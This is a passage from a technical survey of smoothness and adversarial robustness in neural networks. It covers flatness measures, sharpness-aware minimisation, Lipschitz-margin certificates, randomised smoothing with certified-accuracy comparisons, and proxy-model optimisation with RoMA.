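Dinh's group pointed out that one can change a network's flatness at will by rescaling its weights, which is a problem for any claim that flatness goes with robustness. Stutz and colleagues measured this effect in one adversarially trained network. The largest second derivative of the network's loss with respect to its weights was 1,990. Scaling the weights up reduced it to 505, and scaling them down raised it to 7,936, while the network's robustness stayed the same.

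They avoid the problem by measuring weight changes relative to the size of each layer, as AWP does. Their average-case measure is

the average, over random v with ‖v_l‖₂ ≤ ξ‖w_l‖₂ in every layer, of [ robust loss at w + v ] − robust loss at w

Lower values mean a flatter surface. The earlier toy network, with weights of either 1 and 1 or 100 and 0.01, shows why this works. Adding the same amount to w₂ affected the two versions very differently, but increasing w₂ by 1% raises the output from 1 to 1.01 in both.

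Across the networks Stutz and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this measure and the robust loss on test images was 0.85. They also measured the effect of the worst weight change within a much smaller ball, and the correlation was only 0.54. Wu's group had argued that the worst directions matter most. Both findings can hold, because random changes may measure flatness well even if training against them does little. The worst-case measure is also more sensitive to the size of the ball, which makes networks harder to compare.

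The individual results show what the correlation between flatness and robust accuracy depends on. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack on 1,000 test images, and flatness is measured at the end of training.

| Training method | Rise in loss under random weight changes | Robust accuracy at the end | Robust accuracy with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 1.21 | 37.2% | 45.4% |
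| Averaging the weights over training | 1.28 | 40.0% | 47.0% |
| Entropy-SGD, which seeks flat minima | 0.28 | 41.4% | 43.1% |
| TRADES | 0.57 | 43.3% | 46.6% |
| AWP | 0.35 | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 51.1% | 51.1% |

Without early stopping, flatter networks are generally more robust. With early stopping, most differences in robustness shrink to a point or two, which is little more than chance variation for 1,000 images. So flatness at the end of training mostly indicates how badly a network has overfitted. It doesn't rank the methods by the best robustness they can reach, since Entropy-SGD produced the flattest surface of the six but had the lowest accuracy with early stopping.

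Robust loss can also change without a similar change in robust accuracy. With ten labels, a network that guesses at random has a loss of about 2.3, and an overfitted network's robust loss can reach 4 because it is so confident in its wrong answers. Reducing the loss from 4 to 3 mostly makes those answers less confident without correcting them. The correlation of 0.85 is with robust loss, so it is weaker evidence about robust accuracy.

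### Flat weights without adversarial inputs

*Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), which Foret's group introduced in 2020 to improve ordinary accuracy, amounts to AWP without the attack on the images. It minimises the highest loss within a small ball of weights:

minimise over w the largest value, over all v with ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ, of the average loss(x, y; w + v)

In practice, SAM takes a single step of length ρ up the weight gradient, recalculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Each update therefore needs two backward passes instead of one.

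Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, report that SAM alone makes networks more robust without lowering clean accuracy. This is a different group from the one that developed TRADES. They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack and an L2 budget of 32/255:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
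|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SGD) | 94.5% | 31.7% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 84.5% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 89.2% | 84.8% |

SAM adds 20 points, about two fifths of what adversarial training adds. AutoAttack reduced the SAM network's accuracy by 6.8 points more than PGD did, compared with 9.8 points for the ordinary network, so there is no obvious sign of gradient masking.

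The L2 budget of 32/255 is very small, though, at a quarter of RobustBench's 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, moves each by little more than half a step on the 0-to-255 scale. Zhang and colleagues do not report results at the usual budget of 8/255, where ordinary networks have a robust accuracy of zero. SAM might raise the budget at which a network fails without making it robust at the usual one.

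The size of the gain also depends on the baseline optimiser and the architecture. On CIFAR-100, the paper's headline result is an increase from 3.4% to 25.4%, but the 3.4% comes from a network trained with the Adam optimiser, and ordinary SGD reached 11.4%. On CIFAR-10, SAM added 11.9 points for the ResNet-18, 2.4 points for a larger WideResNet and 2.9 points for a vision transformer. For ρ = 0.3, the paper gives robust accuracies of 47.8% in one place and 57.8% in another, so one of them is probably a misprint.

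Zhang and colleagues suggest SAM for cases where clean accuracy matters most. Even then, mild adversarial training is a strong alternative. On CIFAR-100, SAM's most robust setting had 77.8% clean and 30.1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training with an L2 budget of only 16/255 had nearly twice the robust accuracy, 57.9%, and its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower, at 74.3%. But SAM needs far less computation than adversarial training with ten-step attacks, and it applies unchanged to text. On a small language model that classifies film reviews, SAM reduced the success rate of one word-substitution attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and of another from 84.1% to 74.5%.

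Their explanation starts with a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W. Changing the input by r adds Wr to the layer's output, and changing the weights by V adds Vx. SAM trains the later layers to tolerate changes of the form Vx, so Zhang and colleagues argue that those layers should also tolerate changes of the form Wr. They call this relation between the two kinds of training a duality.

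They also analyse a linear classifier whose input has one reliable feature and n weak ones. The reliable feature equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability p, and a small change cannot reverse it. Each weak feature averages only η times the label, so an attacker can reverse its average with a change slightly larger than η. Let R be the weight on the reliable feature divided by the total weight on the weak ones. Then

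R after ordinary training = log(p/(1 − p)) / (2nη)

R after adversarial training = log(p/(1 − p)) / (2n(η − ε))

R after SAM ≈ (1 + ⅔ρ²) × R after ordinary training

Both methods increase reliance on the reliable feature, but adversarial training does so much more. With η = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, adversarial training doubles R, while SAM with ρ = 0.1 raises it by less than 1%. The comparison is rough because the weight and input budgets are in different units, but it agrees with the experiments, where SAM also has the weaker effect.

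### How a weight change can imitate an input change

The duality argument leaves open how large a weight change has to be to imitate a given attack. For a fully connected first layer, this is easy to work out. The disturbed layer treats the original image x exactly as the original layer treats the attacked image x + r if

(W + V)x = W(x + r), which means Vx = Wr

One weight change that satisfies this is V = W r xᵀ/‖x‖₂², and its size obeys

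‖V‖/‖W‖ ≤ ‖r‖₂/‖x‖₂

A CIFAR-10 image with colour values around the middle of the range has a length of about 28. Changing every value by 8/255 makes a change of length 1.74, about 6% of the image's length. A weight change of at most 6% can therefore reproduce any such attack on that image, so if no weight change of that size alters the network's answer, no such attack will either. AWP's usual budget of 0.5% is guaranteed to cover only input changes up to a length of about 0.14.

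The gradients are linked in the same way:

‖∇x loss‖₂ ≤ (‖W‖/‖x‖₂) × ‖∇W loss‖

For a single image, a small gradient with respect to the first-layer weights means that the input gradient is also small, as long as the weights are not large compared with the image.

The link between weight changes and attacks on the input weakens when the loss is averaged over several images. SAM and AWP search for the weight change that most increases the average loss over a batch. A weight change that imitates an attack on one image affects the other images differently and may not harm them. If it raises one image's loss by 5 in a batch of 128 and leaves the other losses unchanged, the average rises by only about 0.04. The average loss can therefore be flat in the weights even though every image has an adversarial example nearby. Similarly, the weight gradients of different images cancel out at a minimum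 of the average loss, although the individual gradients need not be zero.

Convolutional layers weaken it further because they apply the same small filters at every position in the image, so changing a filter affects every position. The first layer of a typical CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 has 64 filters with 27 weights each, or 1,728 weights. An attacker can choose 3,072 colour values independently, so changes to those weights cannot reproduce every attack.

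Flatness in a later layer's weights is weak evidence that the loss is flat around the image, unless something also limits the sensitivity of all the earlier layers. Changing the last layer's weights can have the same effect as changing the features entering that layer, but a tiny change to the image may cause a large change in those features.

### Flat regions where the network is wrong

Walter and colleagues turned the last-layer version of this argument into a theorem. Write φ(x) for the features that enter the last layer, w for that layer's weights and p_j for the probability of label j. They define *relative sharpness* as the squared norm of w times the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight in w. For cross-entropy, this becomes

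κ = ‖w‖² × ‖φ(x)‖² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + … + p_k(1 − p_k))

The theorem assumes that

- every input has a length of at most 1
- φ has a Lipschitz constant of at most L
- the features have a length of at least a
- w is at a minimum of the loss

Then for every input change r of length at most ε, with k labels and m features,

loss(x + r) − loss(x) ≤ ε²L²κ/(2a²) + ε³kmL⁶/(24a³)

Lower sharpness reduces the first term on the right but not the second. With a perfectly flat last layer (κ = 0), ten labels, 512 features, a = 1 and L = 10, the bound reaches log 2, the lowest loss at which a network can be wrong, at ε ≈ 0.0015. That is 0.15% of the largest allowed image length, while attacks at 8/255 change an image by about 6% of its length. Walter and colleagues say they do not intend the bound to be tight. It shows how flatness could help close to an image, and why making the last layer flatter stops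 helping beyond some distance.

The bound also leaves out the slope term by assuming that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, but training brings only the average slope to zero. For a single image, the last layer's weight gradient is zero only if the network gives the correct label a probability of exactly 1. Otherwise a slope term remains, and for small enough changes it outweighs the curvature term.

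Their experiments test the role of sharpness without retraining. Multiplying the last layer's weights by a number s greater than 1 multiplies every score by s (ignoring constant terms). The network gives the same answers but with more confidence. As s increases, ‖w‖² grows by a factor of s², but the terms p(1 − p) shrink exponentially, so κ falls towards zero. With two labels and a lead of 5, for example, s = 10 divides κ by more than 10¹⁷.

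Walter and colleagues followed weak attacks on scaled versions of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. With s = 50, the loss stayed almost constant for most of an attack's path and then rose abruptly. The flat stretch was longer for images on which the original network had lower sharpness, although this relation was weaker on CIFAR-100. They found the same general pattern in three other architectures.

In a stronger test, ten steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced the original network's accuracy to 0%, while the version with s = 100 kept its clean accuracy of 93%. Yet the scaled networks misclassified every adversarial example built on the original network, because their predictions are identical to the original's. Scaling had only hidden the gradient, as defensive distillation did. A network can therefore have very low relative sharpness and high accuracy under PGD without being any more robust.

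Walter and colleagues also measured sharpness at each step of an attack on the unscaled network. It rose until around the point where the label changed, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept climbing. They call this flat region the "Uncanny Valley". The formula for κ explains this, because p(1 − p) is largest when the network is undecided and approaches zero as it becomes certain. With two labels, this product is 0.25 at the boundary and about 0.01 when the correct label's probability has fallen to 0.01. Low sharpness at an input therefore indicates that the network is confident, whether or not its label is correct.

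Adversarially trained networks have the same flat regions, but further from the original input. *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of this work, reports that networks trained with budgets above 5/255 stayed in sharp regions under attacks of 12/255. Attacks of 24/255 with 50 steps reached flat regions in some of these networks. Prompt attacks on three language models rarely reached a truly flat region, probably because text changes in whole tokens and the available attacks are weaker.

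Adversarial examples from a long attack can be unusually flat. In a preliminary result, Walter and colleagues used a threshold on sharpness to separate attacked CIFAR-10 images from clean ones with about 92% accuracy. An attacker who knew about the threshold could evade it by stopping the search earlier or by looking for an adversarial example with ordinary sharpness. Adaptive attacks have defeated other detectors in similar ways.

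### Learning rate and input curvature

Training can find flatter weights without any added penalty, simply by taking larger steps. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction of the weights is roughly ½hw², where h is the curvature and w the distance from the minimum. With a learning rate η, each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηh. The distance shrinks only if

h < 2/η

When a minimum is too sharp for the learning rate, each step overshoots by more than the last, and training moves away from it. A learning rate of 0.1 rules out minima with curvature above 20, while 0.01 allows curvature up to 200. The random batches and momentum used in real training change the limit, but larger learning rates still tend to lead to flatter minima.

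Mehrpanah and colleagues rely on this effect for their result that a larger learning rate lowers input curvature. To relate the weights to the inputs, they use a ratio like the one in the gradient inequality above, which compares the size of each layer's input with the size of its weights. They assume that this ratio, adjusted for how sensitive each layer's input is to the image and summed over all layers, does not fall as the learning rate rises. This assumption is not guaranteed to hold. In their transformer experiments, the attention weights grew with the learning rate, which would tend to lower the ratio in those layers.

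Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, studied how the learning rate affects robustness to attackers who cannot see the weights. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, raising it improved robustness by up to 28% against attacks that query the network directly, while lowering it improved robustness by up to 64% against attacks transferred from other networks. They attribute the difference to smoothness. Fooling a smoother network takes larger changes to the input, but its gradients are also more similar to those of the attacker's substitute network, so transferred attacks work better on it.

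The theoretical argument for the transfer result is weaker than the experiments. It uses an upper bound on the chance that an attack transfers. Higher curvature in the target raises this bound and only less similar gradients can lower it, so the claim depends on the similarity falling enough to outweigh the curvature.

They also searched for settings that balance robustness to the two kinds of attack, and found the best compromises in systems that spread training and classification over several networks. Even when a rough loss surface stops transferred attacks, the adversarial examples around an image remain, and an attacker who can query the network finds them more easily than on a smooth surface.

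## Smoothness with a guarantee

Attacks can only put an upper limit on a network's robust accuracy, while certificates put a lower limit on it. Researchers obtain certificates from smoothness mainly by building a network whose slope cannot exceed a known limit, or by averaging an existing network's outputs over random noise.

### The margin certificate

Suppose that a network's scores have a known Lipschitz constant L in the L2 norm. Let y be the label with the highest score. A change r to the input moves the score of y by a and the score of some other label by b, so y's lead over that label shrinks by at most |a| + |b|. The Lipschitz constant limits the two shifts together:

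√(a² + b²) ≤ L‖r‖₂

Under this limit, |a| + |b| is largest when the two shifts are equal in size, and it then comes to √2 L‖r‖₂. No label can overtake y while this is smaller than y's lead over the runner-up. The answer therefore stays the same for every change shorter than

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 L)

Suppose a network with L = 1 gives "cat" a score of 2.0 and "dog", the next-highest class, a score of 1.2. The gap is 0.8 and R is 0.57, so no perturbation within RobustBench's L2 limit of 0.5 can change the answer. If L were 10, the same scores would give an R of only 0.057.

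Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this relation to certify networks and to train them for larger certified distances. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states it for other norms as well. For L-infinity, the divisor is 2L instead of √2 L, with L measured in that norm.

Once L is known, computing the certificate takes a single forward pass. Multiplying all the scores by 100 also multiplies the gap and L by 100, so R doesn't change. The scaling that hid gradients from PGD in defensive distillation therefore can't produce a false certificate.

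*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary network with a 1-Lipschitz one (L = 1) on the same CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network gave the correct label a lead of 10.2, but that lead vanished within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a lead of only 0.34.

### Building a slope limit into a network

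For an ordinary network, the product of the layers' bounds is too large to be useful as L. AlexNet's product is about 793,000, so the guaranteed distance for a lead of 10 would be less than 0.00001.

Leaving out the ReLU units that are certain to stay off near a particular image tightens the bound around that image. Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, found that this typically shrinks the bound by a factor of two to three. A bound in the hundreds of thousands would still be far too large to be useful, so designers usually build the limit into the network before training it.

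*Spectral normalisation* divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, so that no layer can enlarge a change in its input. A chain of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. However, the other singular values may be much smaller than 1. If each of ten layers halves the difference between a cat image and a dog image, only about a thousandth of it reaches the scores. The bound of 1 still holds, but the top score's lead over the others is then so small that the certificate covers only tiny changes to the input.

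*Orthogonal layers* avoid this loss. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, which makes every singular value equal to 1, so the layer preserves the length of every change. For a chain of these layers, the product of the bounds is exactly the true constant. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep weights orthogonal during training:

- **Add a penalty** on the difference between WᵀW and I. This is simple, but the weights end up only close to orthogonal, so the limit is not strict.
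- **Calculate the weights from free parameters.** For any square matrix θ, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal. In two dimensions it is a rotation, and training adjusts the angle.
- **Change the training step** so that it moves from one orthogonal matrix to another, much as a traveller on a globe stays on its surface.

The activation function can also reduce the slope unnecessarily. Suppose a network with one hidden layer has to compute |x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Its first layer turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), which preserves length. ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so a last layer of norm 1 can produce |x|/2 at best. *GroupSort* keeps all the values and sorts them within small groups. It turns the pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and subtracting the second value from the first and dividing by √2 gives |x|.

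ReLU can still work if the network also adds the layer's input to its output, as residual networks do. For example, x − 2 max(0, x) equals −|x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. It is still unknown whether the same holds for functions with several outputs, which a classifier with many labels would need.

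Attention, the central operation of transformers, is harder to bound because it multiplies parts of its input together, so its slope can increase without limit as the input grows. Researchers have designed Lipschitz substitutes for it, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

The training loss has to reward large leads, because limiting the slope does not produce them by itself. To certify a radius ε, the correct label needs a lead of more than √2 Lε. A common method subtracts this amount from the correct label's score before calculating the cross-entropy loss. The network then reduces its loss by widening the lead, and it can't do so just by scaling up its weights.

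### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify a classifier of any design, including one with no useful Lipschitz bound. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the *base classifier* on each copy and returns the most common label. Unlike plain noise training, it uses noise for every prediction as well as during training.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much robustness this gives. Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer is then constant within an L2 distance of

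R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. It converts 0.99 to 2.33 standard deviations and 0.01 to −2.33. With σ = 0.5 and these two probabilities,

R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. Changing the image by r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The worst possible base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to r, so that the cloud moves straight towards the wrong side. The probability of the original label then falls to

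Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖r‖₂/σ )

In the example, the worst-case probability of the top class falls from 99% to 91% after a move of 0.5, to 63% after a move of 1, and to 50% at 1.16. Any other base classifier with the same p_A gives the top class at least this much probability at each distance. Since the actual base classifier could be the worst case, the two probabilities alone can't justify a larger radius.

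Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave a shorter proof that links this result to the margin certificate in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. They showed that Φ⁻¹(p) for each label has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however erratic the base classifier is. The gap between two labels therefore shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, and dividing the gap by that rate gives the same R. The noise limits the slope because the noise clouds around two nearby images overlap almost completely.

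The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 28, which is roughly the length of the image itself and 24 times the radius in the example.

### Votes, confidence and abstention

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common label, then another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on p_A, that label's probability, with 99.9% confidence. They set p_B to 1 minus this bound, which simplifies the radius to σ Φ⁻¹(p_A), with the bound used in place of p_A.

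With 100,000 copies, the allowance for chance is small. If 99,000 of them receive the same label, it reduces the radius in the example by only about 0.02. But the confidence applies to each image separately, so among 10,000 certified test images, up to ten certificates could be wrong on average.

The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies the cap is 3.2σ. Certifying large changes therefore requires more noise, which makes the picture harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues achieved 67% clean accuracy with σ = 0.25 and certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy was 44%, and they certified 12% of images at a radius of 3.

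Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics processor. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 processor-hours, and proposes training a second network to predict the result of the vote.

Ordinary predictions need fewer samples. With 100 copies, Cohen's classifier took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image but abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker could exploit this by moving an image to a point inside the certified radius where the vote is almost even. The true majority label would be the same there, but the sampling procedure would often abstain.

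In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose the noise level σ separately for each image, since some images tolerate much more noise than others. An attacker might then try to change the noise level instead of the label. Sun and colleagues prevent this by using a second smoothed network to choose σ and certify that the choice is constant around the image. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two chances of error add up. On CIFAR-10, the method increased certified accuracy by a relative 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75, compared with earlier methods that adapt the noise. Predictions took about 60% more computation.

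### Better base classifiers

The certificate holds no matter how the base classifier was trained, but its size depends on how consistently that classifier recognises noisy images. Cohen's group trained the classifier on images with the same noise added. Salman and colleagues instead ran PGD against the smoothed classifier and trained the base classifier on noisy copies of the resulting images.

The attack has to average the network's probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on one noisy copy and 0.01 on another. The average probability is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69, while the average of the two losses is 2.31. If the attacker lowers the second probability from 0.01 to 0.0001, the average of the losses doubles to 4.61, but the average probability barely changes. An attack on the average of the losses can therefore increase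 it by lowering probabilities on copies that the network already gets wrong, without changing the vote.

This training raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 49% to 56% on ImageNet and from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably smaller certificates, because it trains the network on slightly altered clean images, while smoothing gives it only very noisy ones.

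Another approach removes the noise before classification. The denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier, so the certificate remains valid even if the denoiser makes mistakes. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) placed a specially trained denoiser in front of an existing ImageNet network and raised its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) replaced that denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model, so neither part needed new training.

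The diffusion model runs for a single step, at the setting that matches the noise level σ. It estimates the noise and subtracts it. If the true noise is σe and the estimate is σê, the classifier receives

x + σ(e − ê)

which is the clean image plus whatever the model got wrong. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that these leftover errors hurt the classifier. They use gradient steps to find noise that the diffusion model misjudges in the most damaging way, and then train the classifier on the denoised results.

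### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) achieved the highest certified accuracies for Lipschitz-bounded networks on several standard datasets in *LipNeXt*. Their network, which has no attention or convolutions, combines orthogonal matrices with shifts that move values to neighbouring positions in the image. Both operations preserve the distance between any two inputs. The training step keeps the matrices orthogonal with little extra computation, so the team could train networks with up to two billion weights.

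The table compares their results with the smoothing results of Hedayatnia and colleagues. All radii are in the L2 norm. Hu and colleagues also trained their CIFAR-10 network on generated images.

| Images | Radius | Lipschitz-bounded, Hu and colleagues | Smoothed, Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 81.7% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | – | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 68.6% | – |
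| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | – | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | – | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 41.2% | – |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | – | 74% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 22.4% | 64% |
| ImageNet | 3 | – | 29% |

The two approaches share only one row, ImageNet at a radius of 1, where smoothing certifies nearly three times as many images. The smoothing figure comes from only 100 test images, but its standard error of about five points is small compared with the 42-point gap. Cohen's group had already certified 37% at this radius with smoothing in 2019, which is also more than the Lipschitz-bounded network certifies. However, the Lipschitz-bounded network needs only one pass per certificate, and its guarantee is deterministic. Smoothing needed about 10,000 passes through both a diffusion model with 552 million weights and a classifier.

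The methods can also be roughly compared on CIFAR-10, because a certificate for one radius covers every smaller one. Smoothing has a certified accuracy of 62.8% at radius 0.5, and therefore at least 62.8% at 0.42, where the Lipschitz-bounded network has 55.8%. At small radii the Lipschitz-bounded network is more accurate on clean images, with 92.7% compared with 75.2%. Hedayatnia's results are not the best for smoothing at every radius, since Salman's group had already reached 81% at 0.25 with pre-training and extra unlabelled images.

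Lipschitz-bounded networks benefit from both size and data. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, a larger network had higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42. This was a form of robust overfitting, which adding generated images corrected.

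Certified and attack-tested scores are comparable only when the norm and the radius match, so these L2 figures can't be compared with the usual L-infinity leaderboard. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table includes one certified network from 2020, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Its developers proved that 32.24% of test images are robust, and AutoAttack left 32.64% correctly classified. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that attack-tested accuracy can't be lower than certified accuracy for the same network and ball, so the network's true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which are 0.4 points apart.

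However, that network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%, and the leaderboard's best attack-tested network keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack at the same budget. The 41-point difference between that figure and the certified accuracy doesn't measure the effect of certification alone, because the certified network has only five layers, while the leader is far larger and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. Lipschitz-based methods now achieve the highest certified accuracy at this budget, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026).

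### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers one kind of change up to a fixed size. Gaussian smoothing naturally gives an L2 ball, and converting that to L-infinity leaves a much smaller radius. Changing each of d values by ε produces a change of L2 length ε√d, so an L2 radius of R covers an L-infinity radius of R/√d. For CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.5 covers about 2.3/255, and the usual 8/255 would need an L2 radius of 1.74. For ImageNet, an L2 radius of 1 covers less than one brightness step per colour value. Even so, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits this conversion with state-of-the-art certified robustness in the L-infinity norm.

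A small rotation or a shift of a few pixels can take a photograph outside all of these balls without changing its content. Text needs a different measure of distance. Brau and colleagues describe a method that bounds how much each inserted, deleted or replaced token can change a network's scores, so its certificate is given as a number of edits.

The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and a correct value of L, but software may not meet either assumption. The usual method of estimating a matrix's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. In a demonstration cited by Brau and colleagues, a flawed program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples within that distance for an even larger share of the images. Methods that approach the singular value from above avoid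 this error, and other researchers have written a certifier and proved its code correct.

A certificate proves that a classifier's answer is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that answers "cat" for every picture has an unlimited certified radius. Certified accuracy excludes stable mistakes by counting only the images that the network labels correctly, but measuring it requires the true labels. For a new, unlabelled image, a confident but wrong answer can have as large a certified radius as a correct one.

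## Searching for designs, plans and policies that a learned model scores highly

Engineers who want a new protein or robot can train a proxy model to predict how good a design will be, then search for a design that the model scores highly. This search follows the same kind of gradient as an adversarial attack, and it also finds inputs that the model gets badly wrong, even though there is no attacker.

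### Climbing a proxy model

In *offline model-based optimisation*, the engineers have a fixed set of past measurements and can't make new ones during the search. Let f* be the true objective, such as a protein's fluorescence, and let yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) be the measured score of a past design xᵢ. The engineers fit a proxy f(x; w) to these pairs, usually by minimising the squared error. Then they start from one of the best known designs and climb, with a step size η:

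xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η ∇x f(xₜ; w)

The proxy's gradient is the gradient of the true objective plus the gradient of the proxy's error, so the search follows both. Suppose the true gradient has length g, the error's gradient has length e, and the two are at right angles. For each unit the search moves, the predicted score rises by √(g² + e²), but the true score rises by only g²/√(g² + e²). If e is three times g, the prediction rises by 3.16g and the true score by 0.32g, so nine tenths of the predicted improvement is error. This can happen even if the proxy makes no large mistake on any past design, because small errors in the slopes of thousands of inputs add up, as they do for FGSM.

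This effect appears in experiments on the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A design is the 5,126 weights of a small network that controls the robot, and its score is the total reward the robot collects. The best controller in the data scores 1,361.6. *RoMA* (Yu, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) reports that plain gradient ascent, starting from high-scoring controllers, produced 128 new ones whose best score averaged 1,050.8 across runs. The search raised the controllers' predicted scores but made the controllers worse.

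### RoMA: smoothing the proxy twice

Yu and colleagues treat such overrated designs as adversarial examples and use smoothness against them. Their method, robust model adaptation or RoMA, first trains the proxy with noise on its inputs and the worst small change to its weights:

minimise over w the largest value, over v, of the average of ( f(x + δ; w + v) − y )²

subject to ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖ for every layer l

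Here δ is Gaussian noise, and v is a change to the weights that the method finds with 20 gradient steps. The method is adversarial weight perturbation with random noise in place of the attack on the input. Yu and colleagues chose random noise because it made training much more stable. They set γ to the largest value at which training still worked, 0.05% or 0.5% depending on the task.

Training with random noise did little to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, partly because the slope penalty that Bishop showed such noise adds nearly vanishes once a classifier is confident. But if a proxy is trained to predict a number with a squared error, the noise keeps penalising its slope however well it fits the data.

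But the noise acts only around past designs, and the search soon leaves them. RoMA therefore readjusts the weights at every step of the search. At the candidate xₜ, it looks for weights wₜ, within the same limits around the trained weights, that minimise

‖∇x f(xₜ; wₜ)‖₂ + α ( f(xₜ; wₜ) − f(xₜ; wₜ₋₁) )²

The first term shrinks the input gradient at this one candidate, and the second keeps the prediction there close to its previous value. The search then takes one step along the gradient of the readjusted network and repeats the whole procedure 300 times.

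Shrinking the gradient that the search follows does not necessarily shorten its steps, because Yu and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient. Much of the benefit probably comes from changing the direction of the steps. The first stage of training has made every network within the weight limits fit the data well, so if a small weight change can remove a slope at the candidate, the data gave little support for that slope. The readjustment leaves mostly the slopes shared by networks with similar weights.

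Some designs, such as a protein made of 238 amino acids, are sequences of discrete choices, so the search can't adjust them by small amounts. For these tasks, Yu and colleagues train a second network to translate each design into 32 continuous numbers and back. They then search over those numbers.

### RoMA's results

Yu and colleagues tested RoMA on six tasks from Design-Bench, a public collection of offline design problems. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the table gives the true score of the best one, averaged over 16 runs. The last row gives the average over the six tasks, with each task rescaled so that the worst past design scores 0 and the best scores 1. NEMO is a method that retrains the proxy at each candidate to allow for uncertainty, and COMs is the conservative method described below.

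| Task | Best past design | Plain gradient ascent | NEMO | COMs | RoMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent protein | 3.152 | 2.894 | 3.359 | 3.305 | 3.357 |
| Molecule | 6.558 | 6.636 | 6.682 | 6.876 | 6.890 |
| Superconductor | 73.9 | 89.6 | 127.0 | 110.0 | 103.9 |
| Hopper controller | 1,361.6 | 1,050.8 | 2,130.1 | 2,395.7 | 2,466.5 |
| Ant robot's body | 108.5 | 399.9 | 393.7 | 378.8 | 468.5 |
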